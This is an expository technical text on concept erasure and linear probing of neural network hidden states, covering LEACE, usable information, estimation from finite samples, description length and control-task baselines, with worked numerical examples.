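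Many matrices do this, and the simplest removes the component of each hidden state along $\delta$. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by mean squared distance. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), first rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, then projects out the direction that correlates with the label, and finally undoes the rescaling. If the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the hidden states is invertible, the formula for a binary label simplifies to

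$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\, \delta.$$

This moves each hidden state parallel to the line between the two class means, by an amount that depends on a linear score. Substituting either class mean for $h$ gives $\mu$, so both classes end up with the same mean.

They show the difference between the two edits with a small dataset. The first entry $x_1$ and the label are independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second entry $x_2$ is the sum of $x_1$ and the label.

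| Label | Hidden state $(x_1, x_2)$ | After removing the component along $\delta$ | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means differ only in $x_2$. Removing the component along $\delta$ sets $x_2$ to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. Because $x_1$ partly predicts $x_2$, LEACE sets $x_2$ equal to $x_1$, for a mean squared change of 1. Both edits erase the label completely here, since the two classes end up with identical hidden states.

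LEACE removes one direction for a binary concept and at most $k - 1$ for a concept with $k$ classes. Earlier methods often removed far more. One of them, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats. When Belrose and colleagues tried to remove 18 part-of-speech classes from BERT's hidden states, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and a classifier could still beat the majority guess, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. They also used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

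*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) separates erasers that work on covariances from those that work on predictions. LEACE and SPLINCE are in the covariance group, and SPLINCE also requires the edit to preserve the covariance with a task label. INLP and RLACE are in the prediction group. RLACE pits a linear predictor optimized to recover the concept against a projection optimized to prevent that recovery.

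LEACE's guarantee applies to the data used to compute the means and covariances for the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to new examples. After LEACE, a logistic regression fully fitted to the original data must output a constant, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5. This result checks that the edit was computed correctly, but testing whether the erasure generalises requires held-out data. The paper also shows that the concept can remain linearly readable within subgroups of the data.

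### What zero does not mean

Even when linear usable information is zero, the hidden states can depend on the label, and a threshold on a linear score may still separate the classes. In one example, the hidden state has a single entry $x$ and the two classes are equally common. In class A, $x$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. In class B, $x$ is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1.

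Both means are zero, so by the theorem logistic regression gains 0 bits. Yet the rule "A if $x$ is positive" is 90 percent accurate. Ranking by the raw value of $x$ also gives an AUROC of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because a random member of A has a higher value than a random member of B exactly when the first is 1 and the second is −1.

Logistic regression fails because the log loss penalises confident mistakes, and the exceptions lie nine times as far from zero as the typical cases. A small positive weight raises the score of the correct class slightly in 90 percent of cases and lowers it nine times as much in the other 10 percent. The effects on the loss cancel to first order, but the loss is convex, so the total rises. The loss is 1.016 bits with a weight of 0.1 and 1.71 bits with a weight of 1, compared with 1 bit for the constant predictor.

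Other readers do much better with the same number. A reader that uses only the sign of $x$ and assigns its prediction a probability of 0.9 gains 0.53 bits, like the 90 percent witness. If a reader can treat each value separately, it gains the full bit, because each of the four values occurs in only one class.

The example is a rescaled case of a construction in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012). They prove that for any convex loss and any error rate above zero, there is a dataset where some linear rule achieves that error rate but the predictor with the lowest loss misclassifies nearly every example. Moving the exceptions from −9 and 9 to −10 and 10 produces such a reversal here. Class A then has a mean of −0.1 and class B a mean of 0.1, so the best weight is negative and the fitted probe misclassifies 90 percent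 of examples. The probe still gains about 0.0007 bits over the constant predictor, so its usable information is positive even though its accuracy is 10 percent.

This example doesn't show how often real hidden states behave this way. The probe fails here only because the exceptions are both common and far away. If only 5 percent of each class were exceptions, still at a distance of 9, the class means would differ in the right direction and logistic regression would find the good threshold. Still, a probe's failure to beat the constant predictor is weak evidence that no linear direction ranks the classes. He et al. make the same point about AUROC.

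A predictor can also have high accuracy and high log loss, but this is less troubling because usable information depends on the best predictor in the family. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a predictor that always gives the correct label a probability barely above one half. It is perfectly accurate, but its log loss on balanced data is close to 1 bit. If a logistic regression can classify everything in such data correctly, others in the family do so with more confidence, and the usable information is the full 1 bit.

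Nonlinear probes can recover much more than linear ones after a linear erasure. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE to the middle layers of 13 language models for three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. They then trained a small neural network on the edited hidden states. On held-out examples, it beat the majority guess by about 19 percentage points on average, and it fell to chance in only 5 of the 39 model-concept combinations. Some of the remaining information was in how the classes spread around their shared mean. When Avitan and colleagues also removed the main differences between the class covariances, the average advantage fell to about 9 points.

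A stricter standard requires the edited hidden state to be independent of the concept. Their mutual information is then zero, and no predictor of any kind can recover the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) aims at this standard, but its guarantees assume ideal conditions that training on a finite sample may not meet. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the hidden states, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, an eraser would have to find a concept that the hidden state holds in encrypted form.

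### Leakage through a second classifier

Someone might erase gender from hidden states and then train a linear classifier on them for another task, such as judging a text's sentiment, hoping that its predictions will not depend on gender. If the hidden states had zero mutual information with gender, the data processing inequality would guarantee that the predictions contain no information about it. Zero linear usable information does not guarantee this, because processing can increase linear usable information.

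Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the second classifier's predictions are safe when it has two possible outputs and the readers are logistic regressions with rounded outputs. Each reader's output is rounded to one of two probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1, depending on which side of one half it falls. Suppose such a reader tries to infer gender from the second classifier's yes-or-no answer. The answer is a thresholded linear score, so the classifier and reader together form another rounded logistic regression on the hidden state. If no rounded logistic regression could extract more than a small amount of information about gender from the hidden state directly, none can do so through the answer.

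The rounding matters because it can expose information about the class even when $x$ counts as guarded. In the equal-means example, $x$ counts as guarded because ordinary logistic regression extracts nothing about the class from it. But a two-output classifier for some other task might answer "yes" whenever $x$ is positive. Its answers would then predict the class with 90 percent accuracy, which gives 0.53 bits of information about it.

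Defining guardedness by accuracy avoids this problem. Suppose men and women are equally common in the data and no linear classifier can guess gender from the hidden states with more than 51 percent accuracy. Any yes-or-no linear classifier can also be used to guess gender, so its rate of "yes" answers can differ between men and women by at most 2 percentage points. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version of this bound.

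With more than two outputs, the protection can fail completely. Their example has four clusters of points in a plane, one in each quadrant. To make it concrete, let the clusters be equally large and centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and let the concept be positive in the first and third. This is the exclusive-or layout again, so a linear probe gains nothing. Now train a softmax classifier with one output per quadrant and the weights

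$$\theta_1 = \alpha(1, 1), \quad \theta_2 = \alpha(-1, 1), \quad \theta_3 = \alpha(-1, -1), \quad \theta_4 = \alpha(1, -1).$$

With $\alpha = 3$, a point at (1, 1) gets the scores 6, 0, −6 and 0, and softmax turns these into a probability of 0.995 for the correct quadrant. The quadrant determines the concept, so a logistic regression that takes the predicted quadrant as input, coded as four yes-or-no entries, can recover the full bit that was unavailable from the hidden state.

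The four scores are linear in the hidden state, so they have the same average in both classes, and a linear probe on the scores would still do no better than a constant predictor. Applying softmax or picking the highest score makes the concept detectable because both operations are nonlinear. Earlier work had argued that a language model's final layer could not recover an erased concept because that layer is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this argument leaves out the softmax that follows the layer.

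Ravfogel and colleagues tested classifiers with two outputs and with more than two on BERT's representations of short biographies, after erasing gender with RLACE. For 15 pairs of professions, two-output classifiers trained to distinguish the professions leaked little about gender. With more outputs, the team found softmax classifiers with only 4 to 8 classes whose predicted labels revealed gender almost perfectly. They trained each of these classifiers together with a second one that predicted gender from its output, so the classes were groupings optimized to reveal gender rather than professions. A classifier trained for an ordinary task isn't optimized this way and may leak much less.

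## Estimating the figure from a finite sample

Usable information is a property of a distribution, but an experimenter only has a sample of labelled hidden states. They have to use it to estimate the log losses of the best constant predictor and the best linear probe. The first is easy to estimate because a constant predictor for a binary label has one parameter. Most of the difficulty comes from fitting the linear probe, which can have thousands of parameters.

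### The procedure

1. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping related examples (such as several questions about one text) in the same set.
2. At each candidate layer, compute the mean and standard deviation of every hidden-state entry on the training set, and use them to standardise all three sets.
3. For each layer and each penalty strength on a grid, fit a logistic regression to the training set.
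4. Keep the layer and penalty with the lowest log loss on the validation set.
5. Measure the log loss of that one probe on the test set.
6. Measure the test log loss of a constant predictor that outputs the training set's label frequencies, and subtract the probe's loss from it.
7. Resample the test examples to get a confidence interval.

With $m$ test examples, steps 5 and 6 amount to

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log_2 \frac{\hat p(y_i \mid h_i)}{\hat \pi(y_i)},$$

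where $\hat p$ is the probe's probability for the correct label and $\hat\pi$ is that label's frequency in the training set. The constant predictor adds very little error. With 1,000 training examples and a binary label, estimating the frequency raises its expected loss by about 0.0007 bits.

When data are scarce, cross-validation can replace the fixed split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses nested cross-validation with five folds. To score one fold, the experimenter first chooses the penalty by cross-validation within the other four, then refits the probe on all four. This gives every example a score from a probe whose fitting and penalty selection did not use that example. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) groups its folds by question, for the same reason as in step 1.

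### The direction of each error

Let $f^*$ be the probe in the family with the lowest expected log loss on the true distribution. That loss is the V-entropy, $H_V(Y \mid X)$. The probe fitted to the training set, $\hat f$, has a true loss at least as high. Since $\hat f$ wasn't fitted to the test examples, its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its true loss. Held-out loss therefore overstates the V-entropy on average, and the resulting estimate understates usable information.

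Training loss errs in the other direction. Without a penalty, $\hat f$ has the lowest training loss in the family, so it does at least as well on the training set as $f^*$ does. The expected training loss of $f^*$ is exactly $H_V(Y \mid X)$, because $f^*$ doesn't depend on the sample. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{training loss of } \hat f] \;\le\; H_V(Y \mid X) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{test loss of } \hat f].$$

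If the data follow a logistic model and the $n$ examples far outnumber the $d$ weights, each gap is about $d/(2n)$ nats. With 8,192 weights and 100,000 examples, that is 0.04 nats, or 0.06 bits. With fewer examples, the gaps grow quickly and the approximation fails.

Xu and colleagues define "empirical V-information" using the same sample for fitting and scoring, so it tends to be too high. Hewitt and colleagues fit on one dataset and evaluate on another, so their estimate tends to be too low. An underestimate is usually preferable, because a positive held-out estimate is evidence that a linear probe can extract at least that much information.

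Held-out estimates can also be negative, which happens when the fitted probe does worse on the test set than the constant predictor. It is better to report negative estimates as they are, because rounding them up to zero would create an upward bias in averages over many layers or properties.

### Intervals, and an example from speech

The estimate is an average over test examples, so its sampling error depends on how much the terms vary. For the witness who is right 90 percent of the time about a fair coin, a correct report contributes 0.85 bits and a wrong one −2.32 bits, which gives a standard deviation of 0.95 bits. The 95 percent interval is 0.53 ± 0.06 bits with 1,000 test examples and 0.53 ± 0.20 bits with 86.

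Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, used a procedure similar to the one above on four language models that accept speech. To study whether such models act on tone of voice, they needed to know how much information about it a linear probe could extract from the hidden states. They trained softmax classifiers with an L2 penalty on standardised hidden states, choosing the penalty by validation log loss. They held out 20 percent of the clips and resampled these 2,000 times. As checks, they shuffled the labels, which brought the estimate to about 0 bits, and tried a split in which no speaker appeared in both training and test data.

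For acted recordings with four equally common emotions, the maximum is 2 bits, and the estimates for three models were 0.93, 1.56 and 1.75 bits, all with margins below 0.1. The task of telling questions from statements had only 430 clips, with about 86 left for testing. Its maximum is 1 bit, and the estimates for three of the four models were 0.23, 0.32 and 0.41 bits, with margins between 0.19 and 0.28. The lowest of these intervals extends below zero.

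The fourth model gave 1.00 ± 0.00 bits, an interval Peng and Nuchged call degenerate. The classes were perfectly separable, so resampling the clips could never produce a mistake. A run of 86 clips without a mistake is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3 percent.

For the other three models, using the model's own output layer to distinguish questions from statements gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83. Peng and Nuchged take the low bit figures to mean that the clips can be ranked well from the hidden states, but that the hidden states contain less usable information than one would expect from the AUROC. That may be right, but the probes had to learn thousands of weights from fewer than 350 clips, so the estimates could also be well below the true values. The intervals don't account for any shortfall from imperfect fitting, because they come from resampling the test set with the fitted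 probe held fixed and so describe only that probe's gain.

### Why a probe can separate random labels

To see why a probe with more weights than training examples can fit even random labels, give each example a target score $s_i$, which is 1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. Hitting every target means solving $n$ linear equations,

$$w \cdot h_i + b = s_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

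in $d + 1$ unknowns. If there are at least as many unknowns as equations, and the hidden states are in general position (no accidental linear dependence among them), a solution exists for every choice of targets.

A probe only needs scores with the right signs to separate the labels, so it can often separate random labels even when examples outnumber weights. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes Thomas Cover's result for random, balanced labels. In large datasets, a separating direction almost certainly exists if there are fewer than two examples per weight and almost certainly doesn't if there are more. The paper extends this result, for Gaussian inputs, to unbalanced labels and to labels that depend on the inputs. Random labels with a 90/10 split remain separable up to about 3.9 examples per weight, and real signal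 also raises the threshold. For a hidden state with 8,192 entries, the threshold for random labels is about 16,000 examples if they are balanced and 32,000 if they are split 90/10. Hidden states are not Gaussian, so these numbers are only rough guides.

If a probe's weights separate the training data, doubling the weights and the bias lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimize the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that as training continues, the length of the weight vector grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and its direction slowly approaches the separator with the widest margin. The training loss goes to zero, but if that separator misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss rises without limit.

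Soudry and colleagues observed a similar pattern in an image classifier. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They therefore advise using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training. This is sensible for someone who only wants correct labels, but it is bad advice for estimating usable information, because the estimate depends on the loss and the model's growing confidence would eventually make the estimate negative.

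An L2 penalty prevents the growth. The probe now minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. For a binary label, setting the weights and bias to zero gives a value of $\ln 2$. The minimum can't be higher than that, so $\lVert w \rVert^2 \le 2 \ln 2 / \lambda$ whether or not the data are separable. If the labels are random, strong penalties will usually do best on the validation set, since they shrink the weights towards zero and leave roughly the constant predictor. A penalty that is too strong also shrinks useful weights, which is why the experimenter has to tune it.

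### Overconfidence

Separable data are the extreme case of a general tendency of unpenalised logistic regression to be overconfident. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that this happens even when the labels follow a logistic model and examples far outnumber weights. When the probe gives a label a probability above one half, the label's true frequency is lower than that probability by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs and many weights, but they saw the same effect in experiments that didn't meet those assumptions.

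Overconfidence lowers the estimate in bits, and a decomposition in Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, makes the effect explicit. Rearranged for a probe, it becomes

$$\text{constant loss} - \text{probe loss} = \text{sharpness} - \text{calibration error}.$$

For log loss, sharpness is the mutual information between the probe's output and the label. The calibration error is the average KL divergence between the true label frequencies at each output and the probabilities the probe predicted.

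Rescaling the scores can remove much of the calibration error. The forecaster who gave the witness a 0.9999 probability of being right had scores of 9.21 or −9.21 and a gain of −0.33 bits. Multiplying those scores by 0.239 lowers the stated probability to 0.90 and raises the gain to 0.53 bits. This correction, called temperature scaling, is especially convenient for linear probes because multiplying all the weights and the bias by one number gives another logistic regression. The rescaled probe is therefore still in the family whose usable information the experimenter wants to estimate. More flexible corrections, such as fitting an arbitrary increasing function to the scores, would take the probe outside that family.

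Berta and colleagues show that the right factor removes all the calibration error if the two classes are equally common, centred symmetrically around zero, and Gaussian with the same covariance. In less symmetric cases, the bias term needs its own adjustment. The experimenter should fit these corrections on validation data, because fitting them on the test set would inflate the estimate.

The criterion for choosing the penalty also affects confidence. Bai and colleagues note that the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. For Gaussian inputs, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found less overconfidence when they chose the penalty by validation log loss than by validation error (*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*). Berta and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the lowest validation loss *after* rescaling.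 This lowered test loss in most of their experiments, although the results were noisier on small datasets.

### Scaling and selection

Standardising the hidden states doesn't change their usable information, because a weighted sum of the standardised entries is also a weighted sum of the original entries, with different weights and a different bias. Standardising does change the effect of the penalty, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses it to keep a few high-variance entries from dominating the probe. The means and standard deviations should come from the training set alone, as in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which reuses them on the validation and test data.

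The grid of penalties needs to be wide enough. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, tried seven penalty strengths from $10^{-4}$ to $10^2$. Of its 120 selected probes, 45 used a penalty at one end of that range. All the fits had converged, but a penalty outside the range might have done better. When the aim is an estimate in bits, selecting a penalty at the end of the grid is a reason to extend it.

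Choosing the best of many layers on the test set biases the estimate upward. Suppose a model has 80 layers with the same usable information, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.03 bits, about what 1,000 test examples gave for the witness. The highest of the 80 estimates will be about 0.07 bits too high on average. Real layers are tested on the same examples and have similar hidden states, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller.

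*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data and describes it as a descriptive maximum. For deployment, it recommends choosing the layer on a small separate set and fixing it before the final evaluation. This removes the selection bias but doesn't guarantee that the chosen layer is the best. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) searched over every layer, two kinds of hidden state and eleven penalties. For each model, 40 of the configurations were within 0.005 of the best on the validation set, measured by the Brier score (the squared error of the stated probabilities). Such a search can find a good probe, but it is weak evidence that the model represents the property at one particular layer.

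### A bound on the sampling error

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the empirical V-information from $N$ examples can be from the true value. Assume that every predictor in the family always gives log probabilities between $-B$ and $B$. Then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 0.5, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\big| I_V - \hat I_V \big| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln (1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

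$\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well the family's log probabilities can match random plus and minus signs on $N$ examples. It is larger for more flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

Take $B = 5$ nats, so that no label ever gets a probability below 0.0067, with 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$. The second term is

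$$2 \times 5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.996}{10{,}000}} = 0.245 \text{ nats} = 0.35 \text{ bits}.$$

This is large for a label with at most 1 bit of entropy, and the guarantee holds with only 90 percent probability. Reducing the term to 0.01 bits would take about 12 million examples. The theorem is looser than necessary for discrete labels, since their log probabilities are never positive. Using the narrower range would halve the second term, but 0.18 bits is still large.

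The first term can be much larger. For logistic regression, a standard upper bound on $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is roughly the maximum length of the weight vector times the typical length of a hidden state, divided by $\sqrt N$. A standardised hidden state with 8,192 entries has length about 90. Even if the weight vector has length at most 1, the bound on the first term is $4 \times 90 / 100 = 3.6$ nats, while the label's entropy is at most 0.69 nats. So the theorem shows that the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it doesn't give a usable error bar at this sample size.

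Unrestricted logistic regression doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption. Its scores can be arbitrarily large, so its log probabilities have no lower limit and no finite $B$ exists. With 10,000 examples and 8,192 weights, for example, random balanced labels are almost certainly separable, so the empirical V-information is about 1 bit while the true value is 0. Limiting the lengths of the weight vector and the hidden states, along with the size of the bias, restores the assumption, and the guarantee then applies to the smaller family of probes within those limits. Xu and colleagues do something similar in a worked case with linear regression.

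### Description length

Two layers can have the same usable information even though a probe needs far more examples to extract it from one than from the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this difference. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, she needs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability $p$, so the total number of bits is the summed log loss. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

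In their online code, Alice and Bob agree on a training method and divide the data into blocks that end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first block with a uniform code, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to send the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have been through the channel. The total length is

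$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j = t_i + 1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Every probe is scored on data it has not yet seen, so this is a sum of held-out losses along the learning curve. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1 percent of the data and the later boundaries roughly doubled each time.

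Here is a small made-up case with 1,600 examples and balanced binary labels.

| Examples in the block | Examples already sent | Layer A: loss per label | Layer A: cost in bits | Layer B: loss per label | Layer B: cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 1.05 | 105 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.90 | 180 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.45 | 180 | 0.65 | 260 |
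| 800 | 800 | 0.42 | 336 | 0.42 | 336 |
| **Total** | | | **776** | | **981** |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 1,600 bits. By the last block, the probes on the two layers have the same held-out loss, so that block would give an estimate of 0.58 bits of usable information for both layers. Layer B's code is 205 bits longer because its probe learned more slowly, and after 100 examples that probe was still doing worse than a constant predictor. An overconfident probe adds many bits in these early blocks, so the penalty affects the code length as well.

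Voita and Titov compared description length with accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, using a probe with two hidden layers on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model. Accuracy was 97.5 percent at the first contextual layer and 97.3 percent at the second, and changing the random seed could reverse their order. Description length was 96 kilobits at the first layer and 115 at the second, and it was shorter at the first layer for all five seeds. Real tags were also easier to learn than random ones by description length in all ten probe settings they tried, but by accuracy in only two.

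These comparisons show that description length can be more stable than accuracy, but some of the advantage may come from replacing accuracy with log loss. Comparing the code length with the held-out log loss of a fully trained probe would separate that effect from any benefit of description length itself.

Description length also depends on the number of examples. As the dataset grows, the bits needed for learning are spread over more labels, and if training finds the best probe in the family, the length per label approaches $H_V(Y \mid X)$. Hewitt and colleagues regard usable information and description length as complementary. Usable information does not account for how many examples the probe needs, and description length still requires the researcher to choose a family of probes.

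### Probe design and the accuracy of the estimate

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, treat every probe as estimating a lower bound on mutual information, as Pimentel and colleagues did in 2020. On this view, a linear probe on a middle layer and a probe that retrains all the network's later layers estimate the same quantity and differ only in how close they get to it.

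They tested this on a 24-layer speech model by predicting which word or speech sound a short clip contained. Retraining the later layers always gave a higher estimate than the linear probe did. For words, the linear estimate rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Like Alain and Bengio, they attribute the rise to the information becoming easier to separate linearly. In terms of V-information, the linear curve isn't an error, because the linearly usable information may have peaked in the middle layers.

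Choi and colleagues also bound the estimate's error using the gap between classes. If a linear probe separates two balanced classes with margin $d$, the estimate falls short of the mutual information by less than $e^{-d}$ nats, because the log loss of a correct answer with score $d$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-d})$, which is below $e^{-d}$. A margin of 3 therefore leaves an error of at most 0.07 bits. They propose the margin as a measure of how good a representation is. However, multiplying the weights by ten also multiplies this margin by ten, so an unrestricted probe can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero on any data with a gap between the classes. The size of the gap matters once a penalty limits the weights.

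Their last result shows how loosely accuracy constrains the number of bits. Suppose a probe for $C$ classes has accuracy $a$ and never gives the correct label a probability below $\epsilon$. Its estimate then satisfies

$$H(Y) - a \log_2 C + (1 - a) \log_2 \epsilon \;<\; \hat I \;<\; H(Y) - (1 - a).$$

For a balanced binary label, an accuracy of 90 percent and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the estimate can be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.90 bits.

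## Baselines stronger than a constant

If a probe beats the constant predictor, a linear function can extract some information about the label from the hidden state. This is weak evidence about the network, because the input may already reveal the label. Hewitt and colleagues trained a linear probe on the input embeddings of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. These embeddings represent each word without its context, yet the probe predicted parts of speech with 90.8 percent accuracy. The part of speech of most words doesn't depend on context, so a probe on a deeper layer could do well using only the word's identity.

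The probe may also learn the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the embedding of "walk" to the tag "verb". The probe then learns that "walk" is a verb from its labelled training data, and the hidden state only has to identify the word.

Researchers have tried several stronger baselines: random labels, untrained networks, the model's own input layer, and simple features of the text. Each rules out a different explanation for a good score, so the meaning of a probe's improvement over a baseline depends on which baseline is used.

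### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be labeled an adverb.

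A word has the same control label wherever it recurs, so a probe can predict these labels in held-out sentences if it can identify the word from the hidden state and has memorised that word's label. If the labels were instead random for each example, a probe could fit them in training but couldn't predict them on new data.

Hewitt and Liang subtract the accuracy on random tags from the accuracy on real tags, and call the difference selectivity. They probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, with these results in percent:

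| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. It has about 1.07 million weights to the linear probe's 46,000, so its small advantage on real tags may come from its greater capacity to memorise. But the linear probe can memorise a good deal too, since it predicted 71 percent of the random tags. Limiting the weight matrix to rank 10, which forces the probe to compress the hidden state to ten numbers, made the probe more selective and left its accuracy almost unchanged. Dropout, a popular way to regularise neural probes, didn't reliably help.

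The probes also made different mistakes. The neural probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural probe found separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them into a distinction that ELMo had not made.

Accuracy can even be higher on random tags than on real ones. With a larger neural probe on ELMo's embedding layer, Voita and Titov measured 93.7 percent on real tags and 96.3 percent on random ones. The description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. In a related experiment, they trained probes with a method that removes unneeded units. The hidden layers kept 33 to 75 units each for real tags and 137 to 481 for random ones.

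### Objections to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks, which assign a random tag to each word, as learnable only by the probe itself. The probe does have to learn the random assignment, but it also needs a hidden state that identifies the word. Because the tag is a function of the word, such a hidden state contains information about the tag. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is powerful or that words are easy to identify from the hidden state.

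*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe predicted 74.48 percent of the random tags correctly, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't encode information about random labels.

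Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controlled baselines, but think the control task is too trivial and too unlike language. The task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best possible model of the task just memorises a tag for each word and guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words.

High selectivity also doesn't show that a probe detects the target property, because selectivity tests for memorisation, not for reliance on other cues in the text. If every false statement in a dataset contained the word "not", a probe that detects "not" would be perfect on the real labels and no better than chance on random labels. It would be highly selective without detecting anything about truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking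 high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

A control task also has to suit the data. If every example is a different statement, nothing a probe learns from random labels will help it on the test set. The labels have to be tied to something that recurs, as words do in the original control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses the position of a hidden state within a model's written-out reasoning. Its probes predict whether inserting that hidden state into a run without such reasoning will recover the correct answer. Insertion works more often for states from earlier positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone.

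One of the paper's controls gives all hidden states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the hidden states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any link between the labels and individual hidden states. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC than controls trained on the shuffled labels. The average gap was 0.263 on the Qwen model and 0.284 on the Llama model, so position alone doesn't explain the probes' scores.

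### Untrained encoders

An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the network under study but random weights. Subtracting its probe score from the score of a probe on the studied network gives an estimate of what training added. Alain and Bengio found that random layers can make handwritten digits easier to classify. Random layers can have the same effect on language data.

Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. The network's random weights still mix information from neighbouring words, which helps with part-of-speech tagging.

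| Hidden states | Accuracy of linear probe | Selectivity | Accuracy on random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 75.7% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 71.2% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 65.2% |

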